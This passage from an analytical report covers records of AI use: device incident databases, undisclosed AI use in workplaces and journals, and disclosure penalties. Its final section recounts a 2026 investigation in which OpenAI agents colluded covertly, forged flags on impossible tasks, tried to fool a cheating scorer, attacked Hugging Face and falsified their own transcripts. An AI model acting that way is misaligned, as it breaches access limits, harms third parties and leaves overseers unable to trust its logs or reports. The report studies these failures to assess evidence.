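The percentages for AI devices come from the counts Babic and colleagues give for each field. In their text they give the second figure as 73%, but 610 missing entries out of 943 is 65%. An investigator who doesn't know when an event happened cannot match it to a software version, and one who doesn't know where it happened cannot ask the hospital for its logs. Manufacturers often cannot fill the gaps later. In one report on the glucose monitor, the company noted that the user refused to help troubleshoot.

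### Whether the AI was at fault

Even a complete report may not show whether the AI caused the problem. Both deaths in Babic's sample involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither report connected the death to the device. Another report concerned a patient whose heart scan had wrongly come back clear. The manufacturer, HeartFlow, recorded an injury but later found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. Someone counting entries in the database would attribute two deaths and an injury to AI devices that probably caused none of them.

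The database's codes do not help much because the standard category for software problems covers both ordinary programs and AI systems, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Sebin and Karaman Sebin judge, without giving a measured share, that such reports "rarely" separate the AI from the hardware, the data transfer, the workflow and the user.

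The TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons during sinus operations, had been on sale for about three years when its makers added AI in 2021. The FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and has received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and other adverse events since, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News in February 2026. The parent company of the firm that sold the device told Reuters that no evidence linked the AI to the injuries, according to MedBound Times.

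The rise is a good reason to investigate but does not establish that the AI was to blame. The second period was longer, and surgeons may have used the device more often. To settle the question, an investigator would need the number of operations in each period and a log of what the software displayed to the surgeon during the operations that went wrong.

Outside the United States, even finding the relevant reports can be difficult. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, examined 20 regulators' databases and found that most do not label devices as using AI. The researchers had to start from products they already knew and search for similar ones. They tried using software to sort the reports, but it was not accurate enough.

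Hospitals also collect incident reports from their own staff, but much less is public about what those reports contain when AI is involved. Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest that hospitals measure harm and near misses relative to how often staff use an AI system, which would supply the figure that MAUDE lacks. But staff can only report what they notice, and they may have no reason to report some of it. Babic and colleagues give the example of doctors who find an AI tool useless and ignore it. These doctors have no reason to file a report, so neither the manufacturer nor the FDA learns that the tool does not work.

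Some faults can't be detected from a single case. Suppose an AI tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The tool may still be working properly, since it gave a 20% chance of that outcome. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are too high. No individual doctor would have seen anything worth reporting, and the hospital could find the fault only by keeping the tool's outputs and comparing them with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

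## Undisclosed AI use and the cost of admitting it

Incident reports miss faults that nobody notices. Many records of AI use also have gaps because someone preferred not to mention it. In *Fletcher*, for example, Hersh didn't disclose her AI use until the judges asked her directly. Surveys and text-detection software can roughly estimate how often people don't disclose AI use, and experiments have tested what people lose when they do.

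### What workers admit in surveys

The largest survey is Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including over 32,000 workers, between November 2024 and January 2025. Of the employees who used AI, 57% said they had avoided revealing it or had presented AI-generated content as their own.

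That figure counts everyone who gave any answer except "never". Around 40% said they did these things at least sometimes, and the rest of those counted said "rarely". Someone who once sent a chatbot-polished email without mentioning it counts the same as someone who passes off AI-written reports every week. Many of the people counted probably broke no rule, since only 41% said their employer had a policy guiding the use of generative AI and 6% said their employer banned it.

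Seventy percent used free public tools, while 42% used tools from their employer. This finding is more worrying for an investigator because employers have no logs of conversations on personal accounts, just as banks had no copies of their traders' WhatsApp messages.

Breaches of policy, such as uploading company information to a public tool, were most common where the employer had banned generative AI. Under a ban, 67% of employees reported them, compared with 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may not work. They may be right, but almost any use is a breach under a ban, and some employers may have imposed bans because staff were already misusing the tools.

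Newer surveys disagree widely about how many people use tools they shouldn't:

- Deloitte surveyed 25,000 people in the UK in 2026, and almost one in ten had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of, according to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026).
- The same article cites a Microsoft report that put unauthorised use at 71%.
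- In a survey by the software company PagerDuty, two-thirds of office workers admitted secretly using banned tools, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*.

Much of the gap probably comes from the wording. An employer may not mind people using a tool it hasn't approved. Microsoft also sells an AI assistant that companies can approve, so a high figure suits its business. The data security firm Cyberhaven also has a commercial interest, but it tracked data movements at hundreds of companies instead of relying on self-report. It found that a third of employees used AI through personal accounts. This method still misses chatbot use on employees' own phones.

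Evidence on particular professions is thinner. Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners in early 2024, when they had little official guidance on generative AI, and found that 20% had used it in their clinical work. In a later survey of American health workers by Wolters Kluwer, which sells medical reference software, about 40% had encountered unapproved AI tools at work and almost 20% had used one. The first figure can be higher because several people may know about the same colleague's use.

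People do seem to understate their own AI use, however. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), an interview study of office workers, cites research in which people reported up to 40% less AI use for themselves than for others. But workers may exaggerate if their boss wants to see more AI use. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees have also been lying about how much AI has helped them. Others may keep quiet because they fear being replaced. In Deloitte's survey, 63% worried that their manager might think AI could do their job.

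### Declared and detected AI text in journals

Researchers can check for undisclosed AI use more directly in academic journals, by comparing what authors declare with signs of AI in the text. Most leading journals let authors use AI for writing and require them to disclose it.

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals, about 70% of which had an AI policy. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers from 2023 onwards and found that only 76 (0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025. AI-generated text increased equally fast in journals with and without a policy. He and Bu estimate that in early 2025 only one in 40 papers with signs of AI use disclosed it.

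The ratio of 40 to one is probably too high. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but many journals' policies place them in a separate section before the references. Their estimate of AI use also comes from word patterns across large groups of papers, so it cannot identify which papers used AI. Some of the policies may have been too recent to affect the papers in the sample.

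Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran 7,251 JAMA Network Open articles from January 2022 to March 2025 through a commercial AI detector. It flagged 195 as containing more than 10% AI-generated text. Only six of those (3.1%) disclosed AI help with the writing. In March 2025, the last month of the study, the detector flagged 11.3% of articles.

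Some of the 195 flags must be wrong. Before ChatGPT became popular, the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, about 70 of the 195 would be false alarms. But the six flagged articles that disclosed AI help would still be only about 5% of the remaining flagged articles, so false alarms cannot explain most of the gap between flags and disclosures. The detector can also miss AI text. It flagged only six of the 15 articles whose authors disclosed AI help, although the other nine may have used too little AI to reach the 10% threshold.

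Another detector produced fewer false alarms on cancer research. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale of the American Association for Cancer Research ran it on 46,500 abstracts submitted to the association's ten journals. It flagged 0.22% of the abstracts from before ChatGPT and 23% of those from 2024, but it could not distinguish text that AI had written from text it had translated or edited. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, reports that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI, although the association required them to.

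That distinction affects who should have disclosed AI use. The obstetrician Matsubara (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many journals require disclosure when AI edits a manuscript but not when it checks grammar and spelling. An author who asked a chatbot to fix her English might reasonably believe she had nothing to declare, but a detector could still flag the result.

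Detection rates also vary too much to treat any one as the true level of AI use. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* (Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal, 2026) cites a finding of AI-generated text in nearly 90% of orthopaedic publications. Orthopaedic surgeons may use AI more than cancer researchers, but differences between detectors and thresholds probably explain much of the gap.

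### When journals ask the author

Some publishers ask authors whether they used AI when they submit a manuscript. JAMA Network journals have done so since 2023 (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*). The BMJ Group has required authors to disclose and describe their use since April 2024 (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*). Disclosure rates at both were higher than He and Bu found in published papers, but still low.

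Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found a disclosure statement in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, though enforcement was not strict.

| Where | Manuscripts or papers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Leading journals in many fields (He and Bu) | 75,172 papers since 2023 | 0.1% |
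| JAMA Network journals | 82,829 submissions | 1.6% in 2023, 4.2% in 2025 |
| BMJ Group journals | 25,114 submissions | 5.7% |
| Cancer research association's journals | 7,177 submissions, first half of 2025 | 9% |
| ICLR, machine learning | Submissions for 2026 | 64% |

The JAMA Network figures come from HighWire Press's *AI and Peer Review*. AlFayyad and colleagues compare the BMJ Group's disclosure rate with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. That comparison overstates the gap between use and disclosure, because a researcher who uses AI for one paper in ten counts as a user in a survey but has nothing to declare on the other nine papers.

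The cancer journals provide a better comparison, because the detector tested the same manuscripts. It flagged 36% of those 7,177 abstracts, four times the share of authors who disclosed. Suppose the detector was right and every author who disclosed was among those it flagged. Then out of every 100 manuscripts, 36 involved AI and nine disclosed it. Of the 91 without a disclosure, 27 involved AI, or about 30%. An editor who saw no disclosure should have lowered her estimate of the chance that AI was involved only from 36% to 30%. Judges and hospital investigators who don't know how often people in an office disclose AI use should be equally cautious about drawing conclusions from a missing statement.

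Authors disclose AI use more often when the publisher asks for it in a standard place. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosures in 1.1% of engineering articles in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. They were concentrated at Elsevier, which tells authors to put a separate AI declaration in the manuscript. A higher disclosure rate at one publisher could therefore reflect its disclosure requirements rather than more honest authors.

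### New York's hiring-algorithm law

Under some rules, the people who must disclose their use of AI also decide whether the rule applies to them. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

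For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The count does not show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posted nothing has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. An employer whose audit found bias also has an obvious reason to decide that the law didn't require the audit.

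In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. The low number is unsurprising, since a rejected candidate who received no notice may not know that software had assessed her.

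### Trust lost after disclosure

People who disclose AI use lose trust, at least in experiments. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in which participants judged people or firms that did or did not disclose using AI. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that she had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

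Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the person said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output, which is roughly what many courts ask lawyers to certify. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It also fell, though by less, among evaluators who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use than when the user disclosed it voluntarily. A person who is certain to be found out should therefore disclose, but few people are certain. If disclosure reduces trust by *d*, exposure reduces it by *e*, and the chance of exposure is *p*, then staying silent reduces trust by *p* × *e* on average. Silence loses less trust on average whenever *p* is smaller than *d*/*e*. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure, for example, that threshold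 is 50%. An author who fixes her grammar with a chatbot faces a much lower chance of exposure than that.

This also suggests a limit to Judge Mooty's approach in *Miller v. Regions Bank*. He punished the cover-up more severely than the original mistake, which raises *e*. That should encourage disclosure from a lawyer like Harp, who was already answering a judge's questions and was likely to be exposed. It will do less to persuade lawyers to disclose AI use in briefs that nobody has questioned.

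In a follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann tried to explain the penalty. They found that observers saw people who disclosed AI use first as working in a less typical way, then as less committed to their work and less authentic, and that these impressions together lowered trust. In one of their examples, a personnel manager says she used ChatGPT to shortlist candidates, and her colleagues may think she avoided using her own judgement, even if the shortlist is good. Schilke and Reimann warn that this loss of trust gives people a reason to conceal their AI use and penalises those who follow disclosure rules.

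*The authenticity penalty*, from a separate project, reports a similar penalty for fiction and other creative writing. In 16 experiments, 27,491 participants rated texts that they believed came from a person, an AI tool or both. In 14 of the experiments, they gave significantly lower ratings when they thought AI was involved. The penalty may be especially large for fiction, where readers value a personal voice more than they would in a discharge summary.

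All these experiments measured reactions to strangers, usually after a short description. A colleague who has relied on someone's work for years has much better evidence of its quality than a sentence disclosing AI use. But a judge reading a brief from an unfamiliar lawyer, or an editor reading a manuscript from an unknown author, is in a position closer to that of the participants.

### Radiologists and mock jurors

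In medicine, a record of AI use can also affect a doctor's chances in court. In a study published in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the two cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

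The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI, and the other four varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes. Brown University gives figures for four versions of the brain-bleed case:

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI had also missed the bleed | 50% |
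| The AI had also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clear results were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI had found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

AI use clearly hurt the radiologist only when the AI had caught the bleed that the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, the share of people who sided with the patient was six points lower than when nobody mentioned AI, but with at most about 270 people in each version, that difference could easily be chance.

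A hospital that keeps every AI output may be storing evidence against its doctors, which helps explain why some health lawyers want to limit what it keeps. The same files could help a doctor who missed an abnormality if they showed that the AI had missed it too, or that it often raised false alarms. According to Bernstein, people are more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict AI once they know the AI makes mistakes.

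A record of how the radiologist worked may also help. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI flagged. When she had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, 75% of the jurors found fault. When she had first read the scan without AI and then looked again after seeing the AI's result, 53% did. The mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions.

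A radiologist could benefit from this only if the hospital could prove that she did the first reading, for example with a note time-stamped before she opened the AI's result. This gives hospitals a selfish reason to keep review records. But real juries may react differently, since they hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Lawyers also settle many claims before a jury hears them.

### When having to justify a decision improves it

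Disclosure rules could still be worthwhile if people checked their work more carefully because they expected to explain it. In a 1999 review of psychological research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People must know in advance that they will have to justify themselves, but not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be interested in how people reached the decision rather than in the result.

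Timing matters because people defend what they have already said. In a 1989 experiment, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked students for their opinions on controversial issues. Students who expected to justify themselves and had already committed to a position mostly produced arguments for it. Those who had not yet committed, and did not know the audience's views, considered more sides of the issue. A lawyer who faces a judge's questions after filing a brief is like the students who had already committed. Hersh's answer about publicly available versions of the cases is the kind of defence this research would predict.

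In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces errors among people using an automated aid. Students performed a simulated flight task with a computer that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Those held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who were not held accountable. Holding people accountable for something else, such as speed, should help much less. Cigna's scorecards tracked how fast its doctors handled claims, which gave them a reason to spend less time on each.

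Results with professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran an earlier experiment with 25 airline pilots, in which telling them they were accountable made no difference to their errors. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The sample was small, but a signature requirement may have a similarly weak effect on experienced professionals, who already know they are responsible for their work.

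For some tasks, though, checking the result may work better than asking about the process. In 2017 Welton Chang and colleagues reported on a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. Forecasters accountable for getting the answer right were more accurate than those accountable for following good reasoning methods, but the second group shared knowledge that was more useful to others. This suggests that courts would improve briefs more by checking citations at random than by asking lawyers to describe how they checked them. A hospital that wants its staff to learn from one another's mistakes has more reason to ask about the process. The comparison with briefs is limited, because a forecaster eventually learns whether she was right, while a lawyer may never learn that a quotation was false.

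Disclosure duties can also produce boilerplate. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found the same statement, word for word, in 95 papers submitted to ICLR. It included all the details that researchers said they expected, along with the authors' promise that they had checked the AI's text and took full responsibility. The statement is very unlikely to describe how 95 separate groups actually worked, but a reader who saw only one of the papers would think its authors unusually thorough.

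### How far penalties explain the silence

Fear of a penalty plausibly explains much of this silence. According to RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, some authors say they have avoided disclosing AI use because they feared biased reviews. That fear may be justified, since Evanko and Di Natale found that editors were substantially more likely to reject manuscripts before peer review if they contained AI-generated text, although those manuscripts may simply have been weaker.

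But many people stay silent because nobody asks. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) asked freelancers how they handled disclosure. The most common approach, taken by 39%, was to disclose only if the client asked, while 7% would not disclose at all. Most of those who kept quiet did so because they thought everyone used AI and raising it felt unnecessary or awkward, not because they were afraid. People don't always recognise or admit their fears in an interview, but this explanation fits the engineering articles, where disclosures were concentrated at the publisher that asked for them.

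*AI and the research assistant* (2026) offers another way to test the fear explanation, using economics working papers. Suppose readers think less of whoever they believe operated the AI tool. If a paper with *n* authors discloses AI use without naming the user, each author has a 1/*n* chance of being that person in readers' eyes. If the paper says nothing, readers still suspect AI with some probability *r*, so each author's share of the suspicion is *r*/*n*. Disclosing therefore adds this much suspicion to each author:

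1/*n* − *r*/*n* = (1 − *r*)/*n*

Suppose readers suspect AI use in 40% of papers that don't disclose it. Disclosure then raises the suspicion on a solo author by 0.6, from 0.4 to 1, but by only 0.2 for each member of a team of three if they share it equally. If authors mainly feared for their reputations, and were otherwise alike, teams should disclose more often. In the raw data, however, solo authors disclosed more often than teams of any size.

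This is evidence against the simplest version of the fear explanation, but it is weak because the tests rest on very few disclosures and cannot separate how often people disclose AI use from how often they use AI. Teams also have practical problems that solo authors do not. The person writing the disclosure may not know that a co-author used a chatbot, just as Renfer's supervisor did not know that Renfer had used one. One reluctant author may also be able to stop the others from disclosing.

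The formula also implies that the penalty should disappear as *r* approaches one, because readers who assume that everyone uses AI learn nothing from a disclosure. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether or not evaluators already knew that AI was involved, which suggests the formula may be too simple. They expect the penalty may fade as AI becomes more familiar. The high disclosure rate at ICLR is consistent with that, because machine-learning researchers have little reason to be embarrassed about using AI. But ICLR also has its own disclosure rules and customs, so comparing it with medical journals cannot isolate the effect of embarrassment.

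Fear best explains undisclosed AI use when people have been asked about it and still don't answer truthfully. At a cancer journal that requires disclosure, the detector flagged four times as many manuscripts as authors disclosed. Some of those authors will have thought that language editing didn't count, and no study has separated them from authors who understood the question and hid the answer. Journals could do this by asking about specific uses, such as translating, editing or drafting, and telling a randomly chosen group of authors that editors won't see their answers until after deciding on the paper. If that group disclosed much more often than other authors, fear of the editors would be the likely reason.

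## The 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents falsified records of their own actions, and investigators then had to use those records to find out what the agents had done. In contrast, H. Gregory Harp deleted his ChatGPT account when a judge asked for his history.

METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. It worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The report is a good test of how much investigators can establish from logs that the system under investigation may have altered.

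### The attack on Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code, or "flag". OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. Many had impossible tasks, and within hours they worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task. OpenAI had not set up an automated scorer to read their transcripts (logs of their actions and written reasoning) and fail them for cheating, but the agents expected one and looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. According to the technical report OpenAI published the same day as METR's,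 agents ran code in 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data-processing system and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

### Three people and six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

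The two sides had agreed on seven questions:

| Question | Answer | Main weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | OpenAI redacted details of how it trained and used the internal model |
| What were their instructions? | To use only the specified flaw, or fail | The investigators paraphrase the instructions without quoting them |
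| What happened, and in what order? | Message board on 8 July, stolen logins on 10 July, break-in from 11 July | The time of each action is an estimate |
| What was the agents' reasoning? | Most wanted information about the scorer | An AI model sorted the motives, and nobody checked its work in detail |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes, mainly from automated checks | Subtle concealment might not show in the transcripts |
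| Did they collaborate? | Yes, on a large scale | Just under 10% of the activity is missing |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because many tasks were impossible | The investigators could not run the main model on other tasks |

The agreement left out the agents' use of message boards during training, which began in May, and their attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. It also left out how training had produced this behaviour. METR could therefore describe what the agents did during one week, but could not say whether they would do it again or how to train them differently.

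The original plan was a single two-day visit, for which OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete this set was. They took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for the message board's name.

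The larger set changed the findings. The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of the transcripts. This was the most important fact about the evidence, and a report written after the planned two days would have omitted it. The investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a project stage, was the name of an agent.

### Estimated times and missing actions

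Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them using moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a reply from a website. They spaced the actions between two such moments evenly.

Suppose an agent saw the time 10:00 at step 100 and 10:20 at step 200. The method dates step 150 to 10:10. But if one command just after step 100 took 15 minutes, step 150 happened between 10:17 and 10:18.

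The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But most of these tests came from stretches with many known times. Where known times were sparse, estimates could be off by hours, with a maximum error of about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the investigators' estimates were within a few minutes of them. OpenAI evidently had the times of at least some actions in another record, but had not put them in the transcripts.

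The estimates are good enough to order the week's main events, but less reliable for working out which agent copied an idea from which. Small clock errors caused the same difficulty after the flash crash. One falsified record seemed to predate the message board, and the investigators think its date or position is wrong.

Most transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity. Some ended early, and others had gaps because the agent's computing environment had reset, which wiped the recent record and the agent's memory of it. One agent found messages it had posted before a reset and wrote that it did not remember sending them.

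To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They found it for 93. For six more they found the agent but not the action, and for one they found neither. METR concludes that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

This test is sensible, and OpenAI would have had difficulty rigging it because the messages came from a separate record. But it cannot detect an agent that never posted on the board. Agents also exchanged files through outside services. The investigators know about this mainly from the transcripts they were given, although they think such exchanges were a small part of the total.

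### The erased message board

The period under investigation began on 26 June, when agents gained administrator access to the package server, where they were already using an earlier message board. Their heavy use crashed the server on 4 July, and two days later OpenAI's staff replaced it with a new one. OpenAI told the investigators that the replacement erased every message on the earlier board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the replacement and had to accept OpenAI's word that they were missing no critical steps.

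OpenAI writes in its own report that its staff took the old server offline and "preserved its storage." Both statements can be true if the new server started empty while OpenAI kept the old one's files. OpenAI's timeline describes particular messages from May and June, so the company could read some messages from those months, either in those files or in transcripts. Neither organisation says whether anyone tried to recover the old board for the investigators.

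Replacing the server was reasonable because staff had found signs that someone had taken control of it. They might have done more to save the messages if senior staff had understood what the server's message board was. An alert on 27 June had already led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. People looked into this alert, unlike Knight Capital's 97 warning emails, but they underestimated what they found.

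### A model that nobody could rerun

The internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either.

In the apixaban case, an investigator could run the stored input a hundred times to see how often the tool left out the drug. Similarly, investigators here could have given the model the same task with an added sentence saying that nobody would check how it obtained the flag. If the agents then stopped trying to falsify their transcripts, their mistaken belief about the scorer would be the likely cause of the earlier attempts. The agents stated that belief many times in the transcripts, but without an experiment nobody can tell how much it affected their behavior.

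OpenAI had a good reason to block access to a model that had just broken into another company's systems. Ezell and his co-authors recommend supervised access to the model for serious incidents. A sealed computer with no network connection might have provided this access safely, but setting it up and using it would have taken longer than six days.

### False tool records

A transcript includes tool records, which show each command an agent ran and the result it received. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of the total, in which agents had deliberately falsified some of these records. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

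All the false records the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. An agent would make a harmless command appear to return a made-up result, then note in its reasoning that the trick had worked. The investigators found no agent using this method to hide a serious action. Many agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts, but the investigators found none that had succeeded.

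The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the AI model that searched for false records missed at least one known case, the agent that had founded the message board. More ambitious falsification might also leave no visible sign. METR argues that agents would have had to progress from crude tests to undetectable tampering, and that investigators should have found some cases in between. That argument is good for the week it covers, since the agents discussed their methods openly on the board, but weaker for the following week, when they gained much more control over OpenAI's systems. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after the agents had gained that control, so the investigators could not completely rule out changes to the board either.

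In their reports, OpenAI and METR appear to disagree about how far the false records reached. OpenAI writes that "none of the attempts that we observed" to manipulate these records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see." METR writes that the agents used their method "to alter outputs in our actual transcripts."

Both can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log from the transcripts it gave the investigators, though OpenAI does not say that they do. The investigators guess that if OpenAI had used an AI scorer to look for cheating, the scorer would have read transcripts like theirs. OpenAI may also have left the small tests out of its count or not found them, since its statement covers only attempts it observed.

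The evidence does not establish that OpenAI's statement is false, though some critics have called it that. But OpenAI had read METR's drafts before publication and could have explained the difference. The explanation matters because OpenAI now plans to rely more heavily on monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, and these are less useful if an agent can falsify the logs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

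### One model reading another's transcripts

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly a billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. For every stretch of transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from one to five. Other copies of the model then summarised the highest-rated entries, and the investigators checked selected passages. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

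Some of its mistakes were ordinary, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice these errors for some time and expect that others remain.

The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as a routine diagnostic. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh, because the agent had approval from the message board, which consisted of other agents taking part in the attack.

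The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. The model had cooperated with other agents during the attack and might do so again while reading their transcripts. Even without lying, it would distort the findings if it consistently described deception as routine work. Its summaries would then understate how much deception there was, and people who read mainly the passages it selected would have trouble noticing.

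Kirgis and colleagues also used AI models to search logs, but they checked each of the 50 tasks by hand, which was impossible here. A second reading by an unrelated model would have been a useful partial check. OpenAI might not want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run a model with freely downloadable weights on its own computers. The investigators could then have concentrated on passages where the two models' results differed. They would still have needed to read a random sample of transcripts, because both models could make the same mistakes.

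Without AI help, however, six days would have been enough for only a tiny fraction of the material. The method was reasonable for a first account, provided readers treat its percentages as rough.

### What the records established

The sequence of the attack is well supported. The investigators date the discovery of working Hugging Face logins to about 9:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI's timeline gives 9:41. They put the first successful extraction of data from a Hugging Face server at about 4:40 the next morning, compared with 4:38 in OpenAI's timeline. The accounts are not fully independent, because the investigators took some technical details from OpenAI and Hugging Face. The order of events also makes sense, since agents posted their discoveries on the board and others then used them.

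At about 1:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think something outside the agents shut them down, but they do not know what it was, and OpenAI's report does not explain it.

The scale of the collaboration is also clear. Counting agents and messages requires little interpretation, and an error of a few per cent would not change the conclusion that hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together.

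Both reports contain evidence that impossible tasks contributed. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of the test, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those mentioned on the board, compared with the roughly 22% expected if agents had discussed tasks at random. Difficult tasks also kept agents working longer, which gave them more time to find the board, so the comparison does not separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of time.

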